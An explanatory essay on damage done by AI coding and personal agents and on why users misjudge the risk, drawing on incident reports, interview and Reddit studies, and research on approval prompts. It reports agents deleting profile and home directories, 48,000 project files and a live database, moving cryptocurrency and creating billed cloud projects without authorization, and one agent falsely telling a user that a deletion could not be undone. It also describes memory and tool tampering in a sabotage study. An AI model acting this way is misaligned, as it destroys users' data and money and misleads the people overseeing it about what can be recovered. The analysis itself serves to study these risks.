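Early in August, a developer wrote on Reddit about asking Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and deleted what it took for the misplaced copy. This was actually the developer's profile directory, which on Windows normally holds a person's documents, desktop and many program settings. The agent afterward replied, "Sorry, typo." It had been using a Unix-style command line, which writes Windows file paths differently,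 and apparently hadn't recognized the directory in that form.

The developer's post is the only evidence, and it is inconsistent about how much was lost. The developer wrote that the agent had wiped "my entire drive", but the command quoted by Tom's Hardware applied only to the profile directory.

Later that month, Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB when an agent tested a cleanup script. Guillemot's agents kept leaving temporary files behind, so the developer asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and empty it when the agent finished. In a post that Campbell (2026) reproduced on Mastodon, Guillemot wrote that the agent tested the script's safeguards by trying to delete the home directory, and that the sandbox it was building "didn't work". Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports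 the loss of an entire data folder and a week's work.

Anthropic's software had flagged the script as risky and switched from Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, which ran the test. Tom's Hardware suggests the switch may have contributed to the mistake, but one incident can't show whether Fable would have avoided it. The evidence is somewhat better than in the earlier case, because Guillemot is a named developer and published an image of the agent's output, but it still comes from one person.

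In the September case, a developer was using Claude Code on Windows to repair software for analyzing historical stock-options data, and most of the work went well, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The agent still had to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy.

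The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there, though it left the junctions in place. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were in the old copy, and the developer believes that the other 48,218 were working files. If so, only about 13% of the deletions were intended. The agent told the developer that it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

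The deletion took 103 seconds and also damaged the project's local version history, which SC Media UK describes as unrecoverable. The developer admitted having no current copy in an online repository. Antipov adds that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows.

The developer has since removed the Reddit post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Nobody has independently confirmed the number of files lost, but the mechanism is plausible and the developer's figures are consistent with each other.

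### Speed and unattended work

Adversa AI argues that competent engineers make all these mistakes too. Someone who types one command and watches the result may notice an error within about a second and stop. An agent can issue dozens of commands a minute and may start the next one before the user has understood the last.

Watching closely wouldn't have helped much in the September case. The script destroyed more than 460 working files a second, so a developer who took ten seconds to understand the screen and stop the script would already have lost over 4,600. The user whose drive Cursor emptied said it took two to three seconds, and the PocketOS deletion took nine.

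People also use agents so that they can do something else while the agent works. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, mention a user who left Claude Code unattended for about 40 minutes and reported that it had deleted large parts of the computer's main drive, including programs and personal folders. Staying might have limited the loss, if the deletion was slow enough to interrupt. A user can stop the fastest accidents only before the command runs, and has to recognize the mistake from the command alone.

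### The spread of reported damage

Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a data security company. They gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and reviewed the results by hand. They identified 344 cases of damage by AI systems relevant to companies, 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

| Type of damage | Incidents |
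|---|---|
| Deletion, including destroyed code | 65 |
| Missing access limits, bypassed safeguards or excess privileges | 59 |
| Disruption of services or physical systems | 30 |
| False or altered data that nobody noticed at first | 23 |
| Exposure of data or credentials | 22 |
| Financial harm | 19 |

These numbers add up to 218. Some incidents may belong to more than one type, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Deletion is clearly the largest type on their list, and they attribute the great majority of deletions to coding agents working without a confirmation step.

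The collection is less useful for estimating what happens on personal computers because it concentrates on companies and includes robotaxis that stranded passengers. Some of its entries also need checking. Halamish and Tokarev list three separate incidents in which agents stuck in a loop ran up bills of $47,000. Because the sums are identical, at least some of these may be retellings of one event. They also say that PocketOS lost data permanently, though its founder had announced a month earlier that the data had been recovered.

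A later version, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, concedes that the collection favors incidents dramatic enough for someone to report. People are more likely to report a missing drive than a wrong number in a spreadsheet, so less noticeable damage is probably more common than the table suggests. Cyera sells protection against these problems, which gives it a reason to stress them.

The collection also can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody counted the tasks that agents completed safely. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December onward, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Rising use could produce that increase even if each agent became safer.

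AI companies' own tests come closer to measuring how often agents misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi also read GPT-5.6's results on avoiding accidental data destruction as appreciably worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September, the newer GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions. A software update can therefore make accidents more or less likely.

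### Why deleted files can be hard to recover

Everyday experience probably makes deletion seem safer than it is. A person who deletes a file in the usual way on a desktop computer can generally restore it from the recycle bin or trash. Commands often delete files without moving them there first. That happened to the photographer in Greece, and recovery software found nothing on the drive.

Recovery software looks for data that remains on the disk after the computer has marked the space as free. Modern solid-state drives often clear that space soon after a deletion. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted a developer's home directory on a Mac while cleaning up an old project. Adversa AI reports that the drive had already erased the data by the time anyone tried to recover the family photos and years of work.

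Version control, which records earlier states of a project, also gives programmers less protection than it appears to. Git, the usual system, keeps that history only in the project folder unless the user also copies it elsewhere. The September deletion damaged both the files and their history.

Users can easily mistake synchronization for a backup. A service such as Google Drive or iCloud keeps the same files on several devices, so when an agent deletes a synced file from the laptop, the service normally deletes it from the cloud and the other devices too. Many services let the owner restore deleted files for a few weeks, but the owner may not notice the damage in time if nobody opens the file for months. An agent using the owner's browser may also be able to empty the service's trash.

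Still, a synced copy is much better than none. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user lost files outside the project and recovered them from a separate storage device and sync software. A Cursor user whose machine was wiped in June 2025 got some files back from Google Drive and GitHub.

Even a real backup can fail if the agent can reach it. A backup folder on the same disk may disappear with the originals, and the user's programs can often delete files on an external drive that stays plugged in. An online copy helps only if the same login can't erase both it and the originals. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* notes that PocketOS kept its backups on the same storage volume as its data.

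In Adversa AI's nine cases, individuals recovered less of their data than online services did. Three cases involved online databases or services, and their owners restored all three. The other six involved files on people's own computers. None of those users is known to have recovered everything, and four recovered nothing. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a general rate, but the difference makes sense because online services are more likely to have a provider or colleagues who keep separate copies.

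None of these reports shows how many people who use agents keep a separate backup. The published cases probably overrepresent people without one, because someone who restores everything in an hour has less reason to write about it.

An agent's statements about what can be recovered are also unreliable. After Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, it told him that it had destroyed every earlier version and that he couldn't undo the deletion. He tried to undo it anyway and succeeded. People can therefore give up too early, although it is a worse mistake to count on a copy that doesn't exist.

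### Actions in the user's name

Backups can't undo messages an agent has sent or orders it has placed. The user needs other people's cooperation to put those right.

One user asked Claude Code to close a specific cryptocurrency trade. According to Halamish and Tokarev, it also moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, from the user's ordinary wallet to their futures trading wallet. The transfer didn't lose the money, but it put nearly the whole available balance in an account meant for riskier trades. Another user reported that Claude Code had created a new Google Cloud project, with billing set up, without authorization. It is unclear what prompted this.

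Cyera's collection provides little evidence of how common such actions are. Its description of real-world damage includes unauthorized actions in the user's name, but it doesn't count them separately, and its categories don't distinguish unwanted messages or purchases. For example, a private email summarized for the wrong person counts as exposure, although the agent may have caused it by sending a message.

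The service usually can't tell that the user didn't intend the action, because an agent in the user's browser works through the user's own device and session. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem* makes the same point about companies, where harm done by an agent can look "entirely intentional and correct" in technical terms. An agent that connects through its own access token may be easier to identify, because the service can record which app made the request, but that record wouldn't show whether the user had asked for the action.

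An agent's mistakes are harder to dispute because they look like the user's own actions. If an agent orders the wrong sofa, the shop may accept a return, but it has no technical reason to treat the order as fraud, and the customer did give the agent access.

A changed setting may do more damage than a wrong order because nobody has to receive or approve anything. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy an inbox, and it creates a rule that archives every message from the bank. The inbox looks better, as requested, so the owner may discover the rule only after missing a fraud warning, possibly months after making the request.

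## How users picture the risk and what they leave out

People decide what to let an agent access using a mental model, a working picture of how a system behaves that may or may not be accurate. Few people are likely to picture an agent creating a mail rule that hides fraud warnings. Researchers studied mental models of computer threats long before agents existed, by asking people what they believed about viruses and hackers.

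### Hackers who want bigger targets

For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) interviewed 33 home computer users and identified eight "folk models", or pictures of a threat that several people share. Four concern viruses and other malware, and four hackers.

In one of the hacker models, hackers are young show-offs who break into computers for fun. In another, they are burglars who look for financial information on any computer they can enter. In a third, they are professional criminals who pick rich or important victims. In the fourth, they are technicians who work for criminals and go after large databases, such as those of banks and shops.

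Someone who holds either of the last two models can easily conclude "I am not worth attacking". They reason that breaking into a computer takes a skilled person's time, that hackers will spend that time where there is most to gain, and that an ordinary home user has little money and no valuable secrets. Wash found that people used their models to justify ignoring expert advice, and this justification is sensible if hackers really choose their victims one at a time.

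Attackers often don't choose their victims individually. Wash gives the example of botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control. A botnet's operator wants as many machines as possible and doesn't care whose they are. The criminals behind infostealers also collect data first and look for valuable accounts later. An attacker who plants a prompt injection on a public web page may reach any agent that reads it. An agent can also delete the wrong folder by accident, with no attacker involved, so being obscure doesn't protect its owner.

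Interviews with 33 people can show that these beliefs exist and how people reason from them, but not how common they are. In *Too Much Knowledge?*, Wash and Rader later surveyed a large representative sample of US internet users and found that beliefs about security differed between demographic groups. Technical training doesn't necessarily remove the belief about targets. *Replication*, a paper on how media shape technical users' mental models, cites research by Assal and colleagues in which software developers mostly thought their own applications weren't worth attacking. It also cites evidence that people with such beliefs may skip precautions against attacks that aren't aimed at anyone in particular. None of these studies covered beliefs about AI agents.

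### What people could say about OpenClaw

In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Some had used it or a similar agent, while others had only considered doing so or heard about it. The participants ranged from people with little technical background to experts who had deployed agents.

Twelve of the 16 participants recognized a general risk but had no concrete idea of what a skill could do. A skill is an add-on that gives OpenClaw new abilities, and may include code as well as written instructions. One participant didn't know whether to imagine "an extension, a script, or just a smarter prompt", which seemed to carry very different levels of danger.

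Participants also had an incomplete picture of what the agent could reach. Several named one or two sensitive things, such as files or API keys (access tokens for online services), but overlooked scheduled tasks, programs the agent might leave running in the background, and browser state, which can include open sessions and saved passwords.

Many participants at first described the agent as an advanced chatbot. Some assumed it would ask before every meaningful step, and realized only while discussing an example that it might continue without asking. When the interviewer mentioned browser passwords and system settings, one participant admitted, "I did not really know where the boundary was."

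Fourteen of the 16 participants had approached agents under pressure, urgency or social influence, without first evaluating their security. One was afraid of being left behind. A smaller number were mainly curious. Participants with less technical experience often expected a friend or a paid installer to set the agent up, and some thought this would make it safer. But the helper may know little about the owner's accounts, and the owner may never learn what the helper allowed the agent to do.

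Knowing the name of a protection didn't always help. One participant had heard that people should use a sandbox but could not explain what it would protect in this case.

The interviews are good evidence that people with quite different levels of experience have these gaps, but they don't show that three-quarters of OpenClaw users do. Peng and Li recruited partly through AI communities and personal referrals, and nobody they interviewed was older than 38. They don't report how many participants missed each item, and they didn't compare the answers with what an agent could reach on a particular computer. Someone who doesn't mention browser logins may still know about them. Participants who changed their minds during the interview are better evidence of a real gap, although an interviewer who lists alarming possibilities also encourages people to say they had overlooked them.

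### Users who worried about access before any damage

A much larger study found users who did think about exposure. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 73,093 first-person Reddit posts and comments about using OpenClaw, written between January 31 and April 26, 2026. A language model labeled each one by what the writer valued, which part of the agent was involved, whether the agent met that value, and any consequence the writer reported.

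About a tenth of the posts were about what the agent could access and who controlled that access. Of these, 2,425 mentioned a consequence, most often exposure to risk (719 posts). Ma and colleagues read a sample closely and found that the writers described access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another ran OpenClaw on a rented server so that it couldn't reach personal files.

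These writers treated access as a decision to make when installing the agent, not during a task. A decision that was sound at installation can go out of date. If the agent uses its owner's everyday browser, it can reach each new account the owner logs in to, even if nobody changes the agent's settings. Some users also gave their agents more access over time. One was arranging a phone number and a debit card for an agent. The study doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show whether people who set careful limits at installation later loosened them.

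The finding that users described risk as access rests on a close reading of 20 of the 719 excerpts, so it has less support than the total of 73,093 posts might suggest. One researcher coded the excerpts in discussion with the team. The risk label also covered harm that a writer only anticipated, so it was bound to include some posts about access without damage. One person could write many posts, and people who discuss OpenClaw on Reddit are probably more technical than people who turn on an agent in an app they already use. The study can show how some active users talk about access, but not whether they knew everything the agent could reach. The user who feared connecting company data, for example, may still have forgotten a work login saved in the browser.

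Risk was also a rare subject. Among the 44,767 posts that reported any consequence, 1,026 were mainly about risk, while 6,955 were about money and other resources. This gap may overstate how much more users cared about cost, because a bill gives them something to write about, while excess access may go unnoticed for years.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) identified only 162 security-relevant posts among more than 25,000 about OpenClaw. They counted only posts that described a concrete security concern, and used two language models to select candidates before reading them. They checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no mistakes, but a sample of that size can't rule out that the models missed a few hundred relevant posts.

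The people who did raise security often knew what to look for. Akhond and colleagues sorted the Reddit posts, together with 180 reports from OpenClaw's GitHub page, into standard types of software weakness. Failures of access control and exposure of sensitive data were among the most common. Reddit commenters made 543 suggestions for reducing the risks, including isolating the agent and giving it fewer permissions. These users chose to write about security, so their knowledge is weak evidence of what the many other users know.

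### Overestimating what an agent collects

People can also overestimate the risk. For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Chinese about agents that operate the screen. They report that some participants "mistakenly believed" such agents could collect internal company files from their laptops or expose financial information used for payment. Others assumed, without evidence, that the companies behind the agents trained on their data or stored it on cloud servers.

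The first two beliefs are not clearly mistaken. An agent that works in a browser on its maker's servers normally can't open files on a user's laptop, but an agent running on the laptop often can. Participants had used both kinds, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which product each belief was about. An agent that fills in a payment form can presumably expose the information in it. The assumptions about training and cloud storage are better evidence that people go beyond what they know, although some may be true.

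Those assumptions also concern what a company collects and keeps, not what the agent's access exposes. The same person can overestimate the collection and underestimate the exposure. For example, someone may be convinced that the agent's maker stores every screenshot, yet never consider that the agent could use an open mailbox to reset their password for an online shop.

One participant accurately noted that an attacker who took control of the browser could open the user's email without logging in. Many others also worried about accounts and passwords visible on the screen, which Peng and Li's participants tended to overlook.

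Fourteen of the 15 participants were men, and 11 had a master's degree or doctorate. The interviews can therefore show that it is too simple to say that users underestimate the risk, but they can't show whether underestimating or overestimating is more common. Participants in both interview studies often lacked a definite picture of what the agent could do, so they could err in either direction.

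### Missing knowledge

The simplest explanation is that people don't know how permissions work on a desktop computer. They are used to phone apps that must ask before reading their contacts. Someone who expects the same of a laptop will reasonably assume that an agent asked to sort invoices can reach only the invoices. If this is the main cause, people with technical training should make fewer mistakes, and explaining that an agent inherits the user's permissions should correct most of the remaining ones.

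This explanation fits well with the 12 participants who couldn't say what a skill might do, those who took the agent for an advanced chatbot, and those who revised their views once the interviewer mentioned specific possibilities.

But some technically experienced participants were vague too. The founder of PocketOS, a software company, misjudged what his own token could do. In the UK survey of chatbot users, self-rated technical skill did not significantly predict who connected a chatbot to other programs at work. This doesn't show that those who did so underestimated the risk, since a person can grant access while fully aware of it.

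Users also don't always notice what they don't know. Peng and Li cite a study by Xingyi Wang and colleagues, who found that chatbot users often had simplified but internally consistent mental models of add-ons made by outside companies. These models could come with greater trust and fewer concerns. Users who think they already understand an add-on have little reason to look for an explanation.

### Credentials that stay out of sight

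A user can fully understand that an agent inherits their permissions and still forget what those permissions expose, because session cookies and stored tokens work without the user's attention. Even an expert would need to see a list of them. If this explanation is right, people should remember the credentials they handle themselves and forget those that work in the background, whatever their training. Showing users their own credentials should therefore help more than teaching them the general rule about permissions.

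This explains which items Peng and Li's participants missed. People open files every day, and those who set up OpenClaw often have to get an API key and paste it in, but they seldom see a session cookie or a scheduled task. General ignorance of permissions would not explain as well why participants remembered API keys but forgot browser logins. Zhang and colleagues' participants also fit this explanation. They used agents that work on the screen, where they could watch a login happen, and many worried about passwords.

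Hammann and colleagues mapped the linked accounts of 20 people, who were surprised by their own graphs, as the invisibility explanation predicts. But invisibility can't explain the confusion about skills, because users normally know when they install an add-on. It also doesn't explain why people adopt an agent under pressure. None of these studies tested whether a list of credentials corrects people's estimates better than an explanation does, so that is still a prediction.

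### Optimism about oneself

People tend to think misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to others like them, which psychologists call optimism bias. A user may know that an agent has full access, have read about deleted drives, and still expect accidents to happen to someone less careful. News reports can strengthen this belief, because the victim often had no separate backup or had left a powerful token in a file, and readers can tell themselves they would have been more careful.

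Researchers could test whether users are optimistic about their own risk by asking them to estimate it for themselves and for a neighbor with the same computer, accounts and agent. Optimistic users would give a lower estimate for themselves. None of the studies discussed here included this comparison.

In Wash's models, the thought "I am not worth attacking" follows from a belief about hackers rather than from optimism. A person who thinks hackers pursue only the rich should consider an equally ordinary neighbor just as safe. The interviews about OpenClaw don't offer much support for optimism either. One participant called it "scary" not to know what else the agent had changed, and several others doubted that they could remove it completely. Optimism may still affect many users, particularly those who never worry enough to discuss the subject with a researcher, but for now it has the least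 direct evidence of these explanations.

### Advice that costs more than it saves

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people reasonably reject security advice because following it would take more effort than the protection is worth. He accepts that most of the advice has some benefit, but objects that experts count that benefit and ignore the time users spend following it.

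Let H be the harm a victim suffers, Δp the amount by which a piece of advice reduces the yearly probability of becoming a victim, and ΔCost the effort of following it for a year. The advice is worthwhile only if

ΔCost < Δp · H

If an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, the average loss is six minutes per user a year. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would save time overall only if it took each user less than about one second a day. For phishing, Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year and again assumed 10 hours of cleaning up, which gives an average loss of 2.22 minutes per user a year. If everyone spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses, they would each spend 365 minutes a year to avoid losing 2.22, about 164 times as much time as the attack would take from them.

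Many users also lose little or no money. Herley cites US rules that limit a customer's liability for an unauthorized bank transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days of discovering it, and several banks promised to refund everything.

Herley argues that experts go wrong by describing the worst case to people who experience the average one. He accepts that if someone uses the same weak password everywhere, including for the mailbox connected to their other accounts, damage could spread from that mailbox. But he says the vast majority of people ignore password advice without apparent harm. His later article, *More is Not the Answer*, adds that users have no spare effort for security experts to draw on.

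If he is right, we should expect people to resist precautions that need daily effort and accept easy ones with a clear benefit, even when they understand the danger. The Reddit posts fit this quite well. Writers who were satisfied with their control over OpenClaw had often set a limit before it started or reviewed the result afterward. In posts mainly about the effort of supervising the agent, the writer's value went unmet about 71% of the time.

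The calculation should also include the pressure that 14 of the 16 interview participants described. Someone who fears becoming unemployable without AI skills sees a lot to lose by waiting until the risks are clear. Restricting an agent also makes it less useful for as long as the restriction lasts, because an agent that can't reach the mailbox can't sort the mail. The ΔCost term in Herley's formula has to include this loss of usefulness, which makes his argument stronger for agents than for passwords.

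Herley's explanation fits less well with people who don't know what an add-on could do, because they can't compare effort with harm. He replies to this kind of objection that users as a group learn from experience and often understand the actual risks better than the experts do. That is convincing for the browser warnings about website certificates he discusses, which people had seen repeatedly without coming to harm. But OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, only four months before Peng and Li published their interviews, and four months of mostly successful tasks can't teach users much about a rare loss.

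### When one grant exposes everything

Exposing many accounts at once does not by itself refute Herley's argument. Suppose someone has 40 accounts, each with a separate 0.1% chance of being lost per year, and each would take five hours to restore. The expected loss is 40 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes a year. If there is instead a single 0.1% chance per year of losing all 40 together, the expected loss is 0.001 × 200 hours, which is the same 12 minutes. Losing all the accounts together is much worse than losing one, but it happens less often than the separate losses would, so the average doesn't change.

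The 40 accounts remain open to phishing and leaked passwords, and the agent adds another way into all of them. If it has a 0.1% chance of exposing them, the expected loss roughly doubles to 24 minutes. The total may be higher still, because someone who has lost the mailbox will find it harder to recover the other 39 accounts. Family photographs that had no backup can't be restored, however many hours the person spends.

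Refunds are also less certain. The bank rules Herley cites cover unauthorized transfers, and a bank may argue that a transfer was authorized if the customer gave the agent access to the account. A refund also can't restore deleted files or undo the disclosure of messages. Users who consider only their own time leave out the harm to people who had no part in the decision, such as the car rental customers in the PocketOS case.

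An average is also a poor guide to a loss a person couldn't bear. People pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fire because losing a house would ruin them. Herley adds up losses across 180 million users, so a disaster for one person, such as the Disney employee who lost his job after the hack, barely changes the total. Even if combining the accounts leaves the expected loss at 12 minutes a year, a careful person could reasonably spend more time than that to avoid losing them all at once.

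The effort a precaution takes also changes. Much of the advice Herley criticizes demands effort for each account or every day, such as choosing a different password for each of an average user's 25 accounts. Giving an agent a browser with no logins is one precaution that protects every account the user would otherwise have left open. Setting up and maintaining the browser may take some time, but the user doesn't have to stay alert during each task.

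The table applies Herley's rule to two precautions and shows how much each would have to reduce the yearly probability of a damaging event to be worth the time it takes. The hours are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out any loss of usefulness.

| Average time lost in a damaging event | One hour of setup a year | One minute of checking a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 percentage points | 61 percentage points |
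| 100 hours | 1 percentage point | 6.1 percentage points |
| 1,000 hours | 0.1 percentage points | 0.61 percentage points |

If a user loses 100 hours to the average event, an hour of setup is worth the time when it prevents at least one event a year for every 100 users. Nobody knows whether agents cause that many, because the public collections of accidents don't show how often they happen. Herley's warning about worst cases also applies to the estimate of hours lost, since the average has to include the many mishaps that take an afternoon to repair as well as the Disney and PocketOS cases.

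His rule therefore still works when a single grant of access exposes everything. It gives users a good reason to refuse to inspect every action an agent takes, but a much weaker reason to skip deciding once which accounts and files the agent can reach, especially if the agent could do the job without most of them. Some users may weigh that decision and reasonably choose full access because they need it, but the participants who had never thought of their browser logins could not have made that choice.

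## Why approval prompts and warnings do not correct the picture

Someone who has never thought about their browser logins might expect an agent to ask before using them. Many agents do ask, through an approval prompt, which describes a proposed action and lets the user allow or refuse it. Users could also learn something from each prompt about what the agent can reach, but most prompts show a single step, and many people stop reading them.

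### What a prompt would have to tell the user

To judge a request, a user needs to know what the action will change or disclose, which account or credential the agent will use, whether the task requires it, and whether anyone can undo it. A coding agent typically shows only the command it is about to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on how agents handle files, points out that such a prompt omits the command's effect on files. Even a short command can be hard to interpret. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a project's setup script is approving whatever code the script contains.

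Often the agent doesn't have the missing information either, so if it writes the prompt, it repeats its own mistake there. Suppose Cursor had asked the founder of PocketOS before deleting his company's data. The agent might have named a storage volume and described it as part of the test system, because that was its guess. It probably would not have warned him that the deletion would also remove the backups, or that a token he had created for web domains made the deletion possible.

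Some steps don't trigger a prompt. Claude Code's standard rules let it read files without asking, so a user who answers every prompt carefully may never learn which letters or credentials it has read. Reviewing the finished work doesn't reveal this either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, notes that an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in the code it produces.

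Designers have not found an easy way around these problems. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents. Users often had to choose between approving actions repeatedly, relying on an automated review they couldn't inspect, and granting permissions in advance that might not suit a later situation.

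Even if every approval prompt were accurate, a user who read 200 of them would learn about 200 actions, but not what else the agent could do.

### Android's list of permissions

Android phones once came much closer to showing users how exposed an app would leave them. Before installing an app, users saw a list of what it would be able to access, and could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined whether people noticed this list, understood it and acted on it. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones, without revealing that the study was about security.

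In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person, four looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed.

Comprehension was poor too. Only eight of 302 respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. Some of the wording was misleading. Shown the heading "Services that cost you money", almost as many respondents thought an app could charge their credit card as knew it could make phone calls.

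Some participants also described habituation, which means paying less attention to something the more often it appears. Three of the ten who knew about the list but didn't look said they used to read it and had stopped. Another participant stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many did. About 90% of apps displayed a permission warning, so a warning did little to distinguish a risky app from an ordinary one.

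A few people's recollections are weak evidence of habituation, and more participants had never noticed the list than said they had tired of it. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* also cites research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time.

Android users could at least learn about permissions from one another, and six of the 25 participants had found such information in app reviews. An agent's request usually concerns one person's task on one computer, so the user has no reviews of it to consult.

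### How often people approve

Agents can ask for approval much more often than an app store does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. Of the 290 incident reports it analyzed, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports counted under both. Incident reports leave out the cases where a prompt prevented an incident, so they can't show how often prompts fail.

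In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's announcement that auto mode would become the default. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

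A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a careful person will approve 97 of them. Irreversible actions seem rare. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used an AI model to classify almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. If approval prompts had the same mix, a user would see about 124 requests for reversible actions for every irreversible one.

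Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to see whether people notice a dangerous request. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, so nothing was at risk. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

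Habituation would produce such a decline. But each tester saw only one planted command, so those who saw it after 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

In its announcement, Anthropic used the experiment to justify replacing prompts with automated review, which blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be on their own projects, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Even if people were three times as likely to refuse a dangerous command on their own computers, they would still approve more than half.

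Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

This is a good reason not to treat every automatic approval as inattention. But users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. People who watch for poor work don't necessarily learn what the agent can access.

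### What people base their answers on

People sometimes answer a request poorly even when it clearly names the data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share data, such as passport information or meeting details, with an online service. In five of the questions, the assistant asked for data the task didn't need. The researchers asked participants about their privacy concerns beforehand and warned them with every question that the assistant might request too much.

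The answers depended on the subject, the sensitivity of the data and how much the person cared about privacy. Participants told the assistant to "always share" in 56% of cases involving entertainment but only 22% of those involving finance. Despite the warnings, 97% of participants shared something unnecessary at least once.

Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the task needed it, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they recognized that it didn't. People therefore answer a request partly based on what they already believe. If a user believes that an agent needs the whole mailbox to find one invoice, a prompt asking for the mailbox will seem reasonable.

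Participants were consistent enough for software to predict many of their decisions. Wu and colleagues built a system that used each person's earlier answers and those of people who had answered similarly. In cases where the participant had chosen "always" or "never", it predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, and 94.4% of the roughly one in four about which it was most confident. Participants allowed sharing in 69% of these cases, so a system that predicted "always" every time would have been right that often. Without any earlier answers from the person, the researchers' system did slightly worse, at 66.9%.

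The system would also have granted 15.2% of the requests that participants wanted to refuse. It could spare people many prompts, but if it learned from someone who habitually shares too much, it would presumably share too much as well. The study covered only the sharing of particular pieces of data in imagined situations. Someone looking at a command on their own computer has a harder decision, because the command may not mention the data.

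### When the agent works against its user

A user who relies on prompts and warnings also has to notice when something is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has supposedly turned an agent against its user. The researchers built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory) and recruited 303 people through Prolific. Most used AI often, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs.

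Each person completed three of nine tasks:

- writing cover letters
- choosing a job candidate
- preparing a medical report
- evaluating code
- researching a question on the web
- finding a software library
- booking appointments and travel
- answering email
- choosing transport

In every task, the researchers had tampered with the agent's memory, one of its tools or the material it read. As a result, the agent might favor the wrong candidate, disclose private information or overstate the price of a competing taxi service. Participants did not know the study was about security.

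The researchers then asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. In the basic version, which showed only a general disclaimer at the start, participants answered "yes" or "unsure" in 8.6% of cases. Li and colleagues count these as perceived attacks, although some may have been only vague doubts. In 2.7% of cases, participants could also correctly describe what had gone wrong.

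Before the tasks, 75.3% of all participants said they were confident they could spot problems in an AI system's output. That is far higher than 8.6% and 2.7%, but the figures are not directly comparable because the confidence question covered errors and unexpected behavior in general, not sabotage. Also, Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but their numbers fit a share of tasks. Their results list 183 people in the basic version, who would have completed 549 tasks, and 8.6% of those is 47.

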